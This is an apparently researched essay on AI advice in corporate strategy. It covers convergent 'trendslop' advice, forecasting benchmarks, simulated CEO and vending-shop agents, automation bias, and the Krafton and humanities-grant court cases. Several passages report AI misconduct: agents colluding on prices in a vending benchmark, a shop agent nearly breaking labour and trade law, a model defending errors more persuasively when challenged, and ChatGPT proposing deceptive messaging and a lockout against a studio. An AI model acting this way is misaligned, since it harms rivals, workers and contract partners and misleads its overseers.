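If many companies rent the same few models, their strategies may become more alike. The most direct evidence comes from tests of the advice itself. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked leading models about seven common business tensions. The models mostly favoured differentiation over competing as a commodity, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. Levina (2026) writes that across thousands of simulations the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, whatever the company's circumstances. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the research, *AI Strategy Consulting*, reports that describing the company in detail reduced the bias only modestly.

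A company that uses a different AI vendor from its rivals may still get similar advice. In the coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), different models gave matching answers much more often than humans, who matched 14% of the time, even when the models had no incentive to match. Nearly all pairs of models agreed less when rewarded for diverging, so a company might get more distinctive advice by asking for it. But the pairs that had been most alike tended to stay alike.

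It is less clear that models are growing more similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures and found that each had become more repetitive. Different models had moved further apart in wording and detailed content but closer in overall meaning, which is probably what matters for strategy.

None of this measures what companies do with the advice. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool made petitions 23% more similar than the earlier average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which studied programming contests, is more reassuring. It found that contestants quickly converged on the same arbitrary number, 42, for starting their random-number generators after ChatGPT appeared, but concluded that AI tools can standardise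 how people write solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. Executives may likewise present different plans in the same wording.

Convergence could do harm even if the advice were good. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that relying on a common algorithm can benefit each user and still leave society worse off. Suppose ten manufacturers each have a 20% chance of choosing a ruinous strategy. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, that chance is 20%. A strategic option also often loses its value when rivals take it too. For example, if all ten manufacturers follow advice to move into premium products, the move does not differentiate them from one another.

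### Staff, consultants and spreadsheets

Other people have always framed most of the choices that boards make. Staff can place the chief executive's preferred plan between two that nobody would accept. Consultants reuse the same frameworks across clients, and a single growth rate in a spreadsheet can determine whether a plant looks viable. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI advice may be "an old problem in a new medium", and quotes the trendslop researchers, who compare a language model to a newly qualified MBA or a junior consultant.

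This reply refutes the claim that framing by AI is a new kind of power. It also exposes a weakness in the proposed restrictions. If the manufacturer bars AI from framing the closure, that task goes back to a chief executive who has wanted to close North for years.

But the board has more control over its human advisers' aims. It can change a manager's bonus, ask the consultants to redo their analysis from the workers' point of view, or change the growth rate in the spreadsheet and see how the answer changes. It cannot retrain a rented model. A company could avoid this problem by running and adjusting its own model, though few boards would know how to check the result. Park's experiments did not cover this arrangement.

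A single AI system may also do work that several departments used to share. When finance, sales and the engineers at North each prepare part of a proposal, they have different information and often different interests, and their disagreements sometimes reach the board. If one model filters the news, lists the options, costs them and writes the summary, anything it leaves out when filtering the news will probably be missing from the options, the costings and the summary too.

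Directors can test an AI system's framing more easily than a consultant's. In minutes and for very little money, the system can answer the same question fifty times with the plants' names swapped and the options reordered, which a consultant would not do. The answers would show the directors how much the recommendation depended on the wording. The test cannot find an option that the system never lists, so the directors still need their own notes. If they write these before reading either the AI report or the chief executive's paper, the notes protect them from the framing in both.

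## Whether AI makes better strategic choices than executives

The case for giving AI authority over strategy depends on AI making better choices than executives do. No experiment seems to have tested this on a large number of real strategic decisions. Researchers have instead tested parts of the work, by having AI systems forecast which ventures will succeed, advise managers, and run simulated companies or small shops. AI has done best at forecasting, and its results in running simulated companies have been uneven.

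### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

Early tests compared AI with expert opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. Evaluators slightly preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 over the human versions, and the model's scores for start-ups correlated at 0.52 with expert judges' scores. But the experts could have been wrong, and the model could have been wrong in the same way.

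*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compares forecasts by language models and people with actual outcomes. It covers 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, all launched after the models' training had ended. About 20 models and 346 people with management experience compared anonymous summaries of the projects, two at a time, and predicted which would raise more. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 on paper, on camera and without any software. The researchers registered the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

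In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 would mean no relation to the true order. The last column compares the money raised by each forecaster's five highest-ranked projects with the money raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by top five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
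| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

Gemini's lead over the managers in ordering the projects is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to judge investors in general by. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so its result overstates how well a company would have done by picking a model beforehand. The two Claude models finished near the bottom of the AI ranking, although they did well on most standard tests at the time. In a second round with 26 projects, Gemini and the GPT-5 models remained among the strongest, but no people took part.

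The managers ranked the projects badly but still found most of the big winners. A fund that could back only five projects would have done about as well using their combined picks as using the best models' picks. But for this task at least, adding a person's judgement to the model's would have made the ranking worse. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

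Unlike a Kickstarter campaign, an acquisition has no clear result within weeks. *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), a journal editor's summary of new research, reports that Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict how the stock market would react to acquisition announcements, and found that these predictions improve the choice of deals. Choosing acquisitions is much closer to a board's work. But the market's first reaction to a deal is itself a forecast, and investors are sometimes wrong about whether two companies will fit together.

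### Managers who consult a chatbot

An accurate model does not necessarily make its users more accurate. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and forecast the price one month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to each other, after which everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. The discussion groups became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

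The experiment's 300 participants all forecast the price of the same share, which weakens the evidence. If Nvidia's price had jumped instead, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because asking a chatbot a few questions about a share gives people little reason to be surer of its price next month.

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim tested managers who evaluated strategic options under time pressure. *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* reports that managers with AI considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but their foresight did not improve.

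In 2023 the Boston Consulting Group published an experiment in which GPT-4 helped its consultants a great deal with ideas for new products. But on a business problem that required making sense of messy company data, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation. Allen and McDonald (2026) note in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* that these consultants also worked faster and got higher marks for how well they wrote up their recommendations. A board that judges AI advice by how convincingly it is written could therefore favour worse recommendations.

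*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial in real businesses, which gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to their results. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15 to 20%, while those who had been doing badly lost roughly 10%. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde describe a later experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, in which designing an AI adviser as a guided "copilot" or a general chatbot affected whether people evaluated its advice critically or simply handed over the decision.

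### Simulated chief executives

In 2024 researchers at Cambridge's business school had 344 people play chief executive in a simulated American car industry, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. The players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, and GPT-4o played the same game. The model did better on the main business figures but did badly during market shocks such as Covid-19. The simulated board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students.

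Allen and McDonald followed with a much broader comparison, using a simulation from business school teaching. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. Its established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first but will decline, and its new one needs years of research spending before it sells well. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides up a research budget that is always too small. A player who misses the sales forecasts badly, or makes losses three years running, loses the job. Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through the simulation and compared their results with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts.

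The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery. Models from 2022 and 2023 did worse than the students. Several from around early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. The later GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 at the end of the year. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits from the old battery but cut research on the new one. Telling them to concentrate on the new battery helped only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini do worse, because it neglected the old battery and lost its job early.

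The students had some advantages. They were taking a course on disruptive technology, which probably led them to expect the old battery to decline, and they played unsupervised. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the fall in scores may not have lasted. Still, the fall suggests that a vendor's newest model may be worse at strategy than its last one, even if it is better at science and programming.

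Another study, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model could weigh conflicting advice. It gave five fairly small models a company whose finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs each had private information and disagreed about how to move money between its units. Over 13 scenarios, the models scored between 79 and 93 for producing workable plans, but only between 58 and 70 for matching the boldness of the plan to the company's situation. Some followed a single adviser, or chose caution when the signals were ambiguous. No executives took part, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better. Each model also tried each scenario only once, and two of the five scored far higher on the hardest scenarios than on the easy ones, which suggests that 13 scenarios are too few to rank the models.

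### Agents that run shops

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measured how much money AI agents made by continuously running a simulated vending machine. The agents emailed suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and collected the takings. Starting with $500, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that failed, for instance after the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive.

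Andon Labs, which developed the test, later extended it to a full simulated year and added suppliers who try to exploit the agent. When this second version launched in November 2025, the best model turned $500 into about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Luck also affects the scores. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a language model improvises the suppliers' replies, so the same agent can meet different conditions each time.

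Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most effective changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff still had to stop it from signing a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law, and from hiring a guard for less than the minimum wage.

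Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

Running a shop mostly involves small, reversible decisions whose results the agent sees quickly, so these tests mainly support delegating that kind of work. Anthropic itself made the project's most strategic decision, to open shops in New York and London, because its staff there felt left out.

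### Why a good test result may not carry over

If a board tests an AI system on an old decision, such as whether a merger in 2015 was wise, the system has probably been trained on accounts of how the merger turned out. Allen and McDonald checked for this problem by asking six models how to win their battery simulation. Four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. When they replaced the simulation's name with an invented one, no model could give useful advice. Changing names would probably work less well for a famous merger, because the dates and sums could be enough to identify it.

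Most tests also leave out how rivals respond. The Kickstarter forecasts could not affect what the projects raised, and the battery simulation represents competition through news items and falling prices. The imaginary manufacturer's rivals, by contrast, could approach North's customers as soon as they heard that the plant might close.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes an Arena version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had agreed prices with rival agents there, which would usually be illegal for real companies. According to *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue*, Neshenko and Ryall show that AI-driven strategies can also settle into tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without any agreement, and that the companies may then stop innovating. An agent may therefore earn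 a high score through conduct that a board would have to forbid.

Making a strategic choice also takes more than forecasting how outsiders will behave. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde note that the result of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer combines the two companies. In the manufacturer's case, whether closing North is the right choice could depend on how well the company trains people. A general model cannot assess this unless somebody gives it good evidence about the company.

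### How many decisions a fair comparison needs

Suppose executives' strategic decisions succeed 55% of the time and an AI system's succeed 60% of the time. Most companies would pay a lot for that improvement. To detect it fairly, researchers would assign decisions at random to executives or to the AI, and the number they would need in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

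Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk, counting errors in both directions, of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. The calculation is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.24+0.2475)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

The test would need 1,530 decisions by executives and another 1,530 by the AI. The next table shows how quickly the number falls as the AI's advantage grows, and how long one board would take at five strategic decisions a year.

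| Executives succeed | AI succeeds | Decisions per group | Years for one board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | About 1,530 | About 610 |
| 55% | 70% | About 160 | About 64 |
| 55% | 80% | About 50 | About 20 |

Two hundred companies could pool their decisions and reach 3,060 in about three years. They would have to agree on what counts as success and assign each decision at random to executives or the AI, which few boards would accept for a plant closure. The results would take several more years, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model they tested. Executives cannot prove that they are better than the AI either, because they would need just as many decisions.

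### What could stand in for a track record

A company can learn much sooner how accurate forecasts of intermediate results are. Before closing a plant, the manufacturer could ask the AI system and its own managers how likely South's workers are to learn to make North's special part within a year, how many customers will leave, and whether South's supplier will deliver on time.

Both sides would forecast the same events, which reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that on 20% of yes-or-no forecasts one side is right and the other wrong. About 630 shared forecasts would then be enough to detect the same difference between 60% and 55%. A large company could collect that many in a year or two. However, forecasts about the same decision are not fully independent, because a single recession could make them all wrong. If the company made ten forecasts per decision, and the results for each decision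 had a correlation of 0.3, it would need $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as many forecasts, or about 2,300.

Percentages reveal more than yes-or-no answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that South's workers will learn the part in time, and the engineers give 60%. If the workers succeed, the AI scores 0.04 and the engineers 0.16. If the workers fail, the AI scores 0.64 and the engineers 0.36, because the AI was more confident in the wrong outcome.

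A good forecasting record is weaker evidence for a report's recommendation than for its estimates, because nobody can test forecasts about the option the company rejected.

General AI tests are a cheap but poor guide to a model's strategic ability. Among 19 models in the Kickstarter study, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, accounted for about a third of the variation in forecasting accuracy. In the battery simulation, the newest models scored higher on a graduate-level science test but did worse at strategy. A company could learn more by running several models through a simulation of its own industry with invented names, provided its managers played too. The simulation would at least reveal habits such as always protecting the oldest product.

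### Predicting outcomes and choosing goals

All these comparisons need a measure of success, and choosing the measure is often part of the strategic decision. Players in the battery simulation aren't told whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Allen and McDonald weighted the three equally and acknowledged that the score depends on the weights.

The choice of weights can change which model wins. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the second model wins by 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.59. Owners who wanted to take cash out of a declining business might reasonably choose those weights, and GPT-5's focus on the old battery would then be less of a fault.

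In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide strategic thinking into four levels. At the first, a company asks what will happen if a trend continues. At the second, it asks what a familiar action would cause, and at the third, what an untried one would cause. At the fourth, it works out a new way to reach a goal that its existing options cannot reach. They see a role for people at every level, starting with deciding which outcomes matter. They also predict that companies will hand over strategy to AI first where they can best measure performance, which may not be where AI reasons most deeply.

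That prediction is plausible, but a company that delegates whatever it can measure risks treating the measured part of a decision, such as the savings from closing North, as the whole decision.

AI can still help people choose goals. It could show directors that their stated priorities conflict with their last five decisions, or calculate how many jobs would be lost for each extra million pounds saved. If directors agree on their goals, they can judge an AI system on how well it achieves them. Where they disagree, better forecasts may narrow the argument without settling it. If the manufacturer's directors knowingly gave up some savings to spare North's workers, a test that counted only savings would record their choice as a mistake.

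## Whether human approval keeps people in control

Most organisations that take strategic recommendations from AI require a person to approve them. The approver is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes and make sure that somebody has really chosen the course of action, but she can follow the procedure exactly and still fail at both.

### What an approver needs

If a director receives the AI's recommendation to close the imaginary manufacturer's North plant only on the morning of the vote, she cannot test it. She needs time, and she needs to know what conditions it depends on and which options were rejected.

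She also needs enough competence to recognise a mistake, which depends more on knowing factories than on knowing software. A director who has run a plant may notice that the forecast allows no time for training, even if she has no idea how a language model works. She needs the authority to refuse as well, in practice and not only on paper. Few directors will use their right to refuse if the chief executive treats objections as disloyalty, or if managers have already told North's customers to find another supplier.

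The last requirement is that her choice would change if the evidence did. Suppose the report had shown that South's only supplier was close to bankruptcy. If she would still have voted to close North because the AI recommended it, the AI was in control. If she would have done so because she had wanted North closed for years, she was in control, but the review was a formality. A board could test for this by asking each director beforehand which facts would change her vote, then checking whether her vote changes when one of those facts does.

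### Why an override rate proves little

An override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change, does not show whether they overrode the right ones, though a company may offer it as proof that they are paying attention. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 15 of the 100 at random. On average, she rejects 3 wrong ones and 12 good ones, and approves the other 17 wrong ones.

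The table compares her with two other reviewers who also reject 15. The last column shows the result if a right decision gains £10 million, a wrong one loses £10 million and a rejected one changes nothing.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones approved | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 3 | 12 | 17 | −£90 million |
| Knows the business well | 13 | 2 | 7 | +£110 million |
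| Rejects whatever threatens his own projects | 1 | 14 | 19 | −£130 million |

All three have an override rate of 15%.

To tell these reviewers apart, the company has to know which recommendations were wrong, and for strategic decisions it usually never finds out. It could instead test them on practice reports prepared by someone outside the review. Some reports would be sound, and ten would contain a serious planted mistake, such as a missing condition or a cost entered twice. A reviewer who rejects 15% at random has only about a 5% chance of catching four or more of the ten. The reviewer who knows the business, and who catches 65% of wrong recommendations, has about a 97% chance. The test needs the sound reports because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

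People probably read more carefully when they know somebody may be testing them, so the results would somewhat overstate how well they normally review. Practice reports also cannot reproduce the pressure to approve a deal the chief executive has already announced. Still, a reviewer who fails on a practice report is unlikely to do better in the real meeting.

### How professionals handle wrong advice

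Some of the most careful recent experiments on automation bias have studied doctors, because researchers can check a diagnosis against a known answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

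Doctors who had the flawed recommendations scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The recommendations were wrong in only half of their cases, so if the sound ones were equally useful to both groups, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the average gap. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. That is discouraging for companies that plan to rely on a training session for directors.

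A better AI system can make its users less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI systems of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the drop in effort, because a principal gains less from checking an adviser who is usually right, but it does not predict the drop in accuracy. Perhaps the recruiters trusted the better system more than its quality justified.

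Approvers who do check an AI's work may be swayed by its replies. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a business problem. When the consultants questioned an answer or pointed out a mistake, the model often defended its conclusion with more arguments and data, in a more confident tone. A director who tests an AI report by asking the same system to defend it could therefore become more convinced without learning anything about the plants, so she would do better to ask an engineer.

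In these experiments, people worked alone on tasks that took minutes or hours, whereas a board has several members and may have weeks to decide. Discussion can expose an error that one person missed, but it helps less if every director has read the same AI report and nobody has brought other evidence.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, suggests that adding a person to an AI system often makes the results worse. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary).

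The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide something. The combination of people and AI did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The combination also tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to reduce its performance. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI's advice.

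This finding is hard to apply to strategy because nobody knows whether people or AI are better at decisions such as which plants to close. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models. Finally, Vaccaro and her colleagues measured performance, not control. A board that rejects excellent advice still controls the company, even if the company earns less as a result.

Later medical trials have had more mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. These doctors scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, so most doctors with access gained little from what the model could offer.

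Everett and colleagues (2025) got better results with a different procedure. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared their assessment with its own and showed where they agreed and differed. Those who saw the AI opinion first scored about 85%, those who formed their own opinion first scored about 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored about 75%. How an organisation arranges the exchange evidently matters a good deal. The small gap between the first two groups also suggests that directors would lose little accuracy by writing down their own views before reading an AI report.

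### People who trust AI too little

Many people trust algorithms too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants watch a forecasting algorithm and a person make predictions, then asked which they wanted to bet on. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person, and they forgave human errors more easily.

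Experts may be especially prone to giving an algorithm's advice too little weight. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people usually gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading.

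Directors resemble these experts more than they resemble the general public, so some boards will probably reject sound recommendations as well as approve unsound ones. This weakens the prediction that approval always becomes a rubber stamp. But rejecting some recommendations does not show that an approver has good judgment, since someone who rejected them at random would also look independent. An approver who is generally too suspicious can also trust the AI too much on a particular question, for instance when it agrees with her.

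AI can also make people think harder. In the Giesswein study that Bana and Julka recount, it usefully slowed the executives' discussion. Unlike the doctors in Qazi's experiment, these executives were discussing their own business together.

This example comes from one company, and a slower discussion does not necessarily lead to a better decision. But the example suggests that a board can keep more control if it uses AI to raise questions before anyone proposes a course of action. It is much less helpful for the chair to present the AI's recommendation and ask for objections.

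### Green's critique of human oversight

Governments have relied on human approval for longer than boards have, and the law often requires it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for it. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people cannot do what these policies require. People are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output, and explanations of that output have not reliably helped.

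He also argued that the policies do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that an official checks every case, even though those checks catch few of the flaws. The approval requirement then makes it easier to introduce systems that nobody should be using. A board might similarly accept a rented AI system it doesn't understand, on the grounds that "the directors always have the final say".

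Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before a public body approves either. He did not want the algorithm to decide alone. For the manufacturer, his proposal would mean that nobody could cite the directors' approval as a safeguard until the directors had done reasonably well on a test like the planted errors.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre later supported his doubts. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation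 bias. This requirement is more specific than most of the policies Green read, but awareness is a modest aim, given how Qazi's trained doctors performed.

A human reviewer who misses most subtle errors may still stop an absurd one, such as a recommendation to close a plant that the company has already sold. For decisions on this scale, one such catch could pay for years of reviews. This is a reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't support telling workers or shareholders that she has examined the whole case.

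### Krafton and the chatbot's plan

The people in the experiments wanted the right answer, but the chief executive in a Delaware case wanted a particular one. Bell uses the case to illustrate the dangers of consulting ChatGPT, and the judge, Lori Will, set out the facts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026).

In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton paid $500 million for Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*. It promised a further $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to $250 million. Under the contract, the two founders and Ted Gill, who became the studio's chief executive, kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

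In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger a payout of $191.8 million. Krafton estimated that it was getting about $93.5 million of value in return. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and worried that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He began to consider dismissing the three executives.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably still owe the money if it dismissed them for cause, and that it risked a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Bell attributes the warning to Krafton's legal team, as do Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the message Will quotes came from Park.

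Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He complained about the contract and carried on. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a settlement or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a plan for Krafton to present the dispute to fans as one about quality, lock down the studio's access to its publishing platform, prepare material for a legal defence, offer key staff incentives to stay, and combine hard and soft tactics so that moderates in the studio would press for a compromise.

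Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely claimed the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It also sent the founders a legal letter and took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop where most buyers would have found the game. When talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three executives, giving the supposedly premature release as its only reason.

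In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill with authority over the release, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and extended the period for earning the payout by 258 days, the length of his absence. She did not reinstate the founders, who, with Krafton's knowledge, had already stepped back from daily work. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one in which he first asked for help.

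Will had left damages for a second phase, which never produced a ruling. Krafton said it disagreed with the judgment and would explore "all legal avenues", according to PC Gamer's *Subnautica 2 set for early access release in May*. But on 1 July 2026 it announced a settlement, without disclosing the terms, and said the sellers had withdrawn the suit, according to the Korean news site inews24. Gill left the studio again under the settlement, according to Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026).

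### Who was in control at Krafton

One reading of these events is that ChatGPT steered the company. Before Kim consulted it, he had a grievance and a vague idea of dismissing people. Within days he had a task force, arguments for each audience and a list of measures, most of which Krafton then carried out. The list included the measures that did the most damage in court, such as the Steam lockout. Kim could also turn to ChatGPT after a colleague had given him a warning he did not want to hear. A human adviser might have refused to continue, or insisted on dealing with the warning first.

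The other reading is that ChatGPT served a motive Kim already had. He had called the contract a bad deal and looked into dismissals before he opened the chatbot. When its first answer agreed with Maria Park's warning, he accepted neither. The final decision to take over came from Kim's exchange with his head of strategy. Krafton also had lawyers and executives who could have devised a similar plan, as companies did in many takeover fights before chatbots existed. Dhanawade and colleagues say the court treated the conversations as evidence of the buyer's intent, which fits this reading better.

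The evidence supports the second reading on the goal, which Kim had chosen. It supports the first to some extent on the means, because the AI output shaped much of how the company pursued that goal. The extent of its influence is uncertain because nobody can say what Krafton would have done without it, and the deleted conversations might have shown which ideas came from Kim. Will did not need to decide this, since Krafton had broken the contract regardless of who thought of the plan.

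Human approval did not protect the company. Kim had weeks to think, access to legal advice, experience of the industry and full authority to reject the plan, but his choice would not have changed with the evidence. Requiring a person to approve ChatGPT's plan would have achieved nothing, because Kim was that person. A rule that sent the decision to directors with no stake in the acquisition's reputation might have helped, provided they saw Maria Park's warning alongside the plan.

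### The humanities grants

A federal court in New York dealt with a public-sector case two months later. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American agency that funds research and cultural projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. Together the cancellations changed what the agency funded, though none was a strategic decision on its own. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

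DOGE employees pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reproduces the full prompt, which required a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could count, and the character limit left hardly any room for doubts or conditions. The Miami Herald reports that one of the employees testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's own staff.

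The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, formally cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. But the judge, Colleen McMahon, found that the DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, according to SDNY Blog. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald had formal authority over the decision, while the DOGE officials had real authority.

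On 7 May 2026 McMahon held the cancellations unlawful and permanently blocked them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) lists her grounds as free speech, equal protection and the agency's lack of statutory authority. The use of AI was not among them, so the officials would presumably still have lost if they had read every application themselves and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons. The case is therefore better evidence about how people supervise an AI system than about whether a court will forbid its use.

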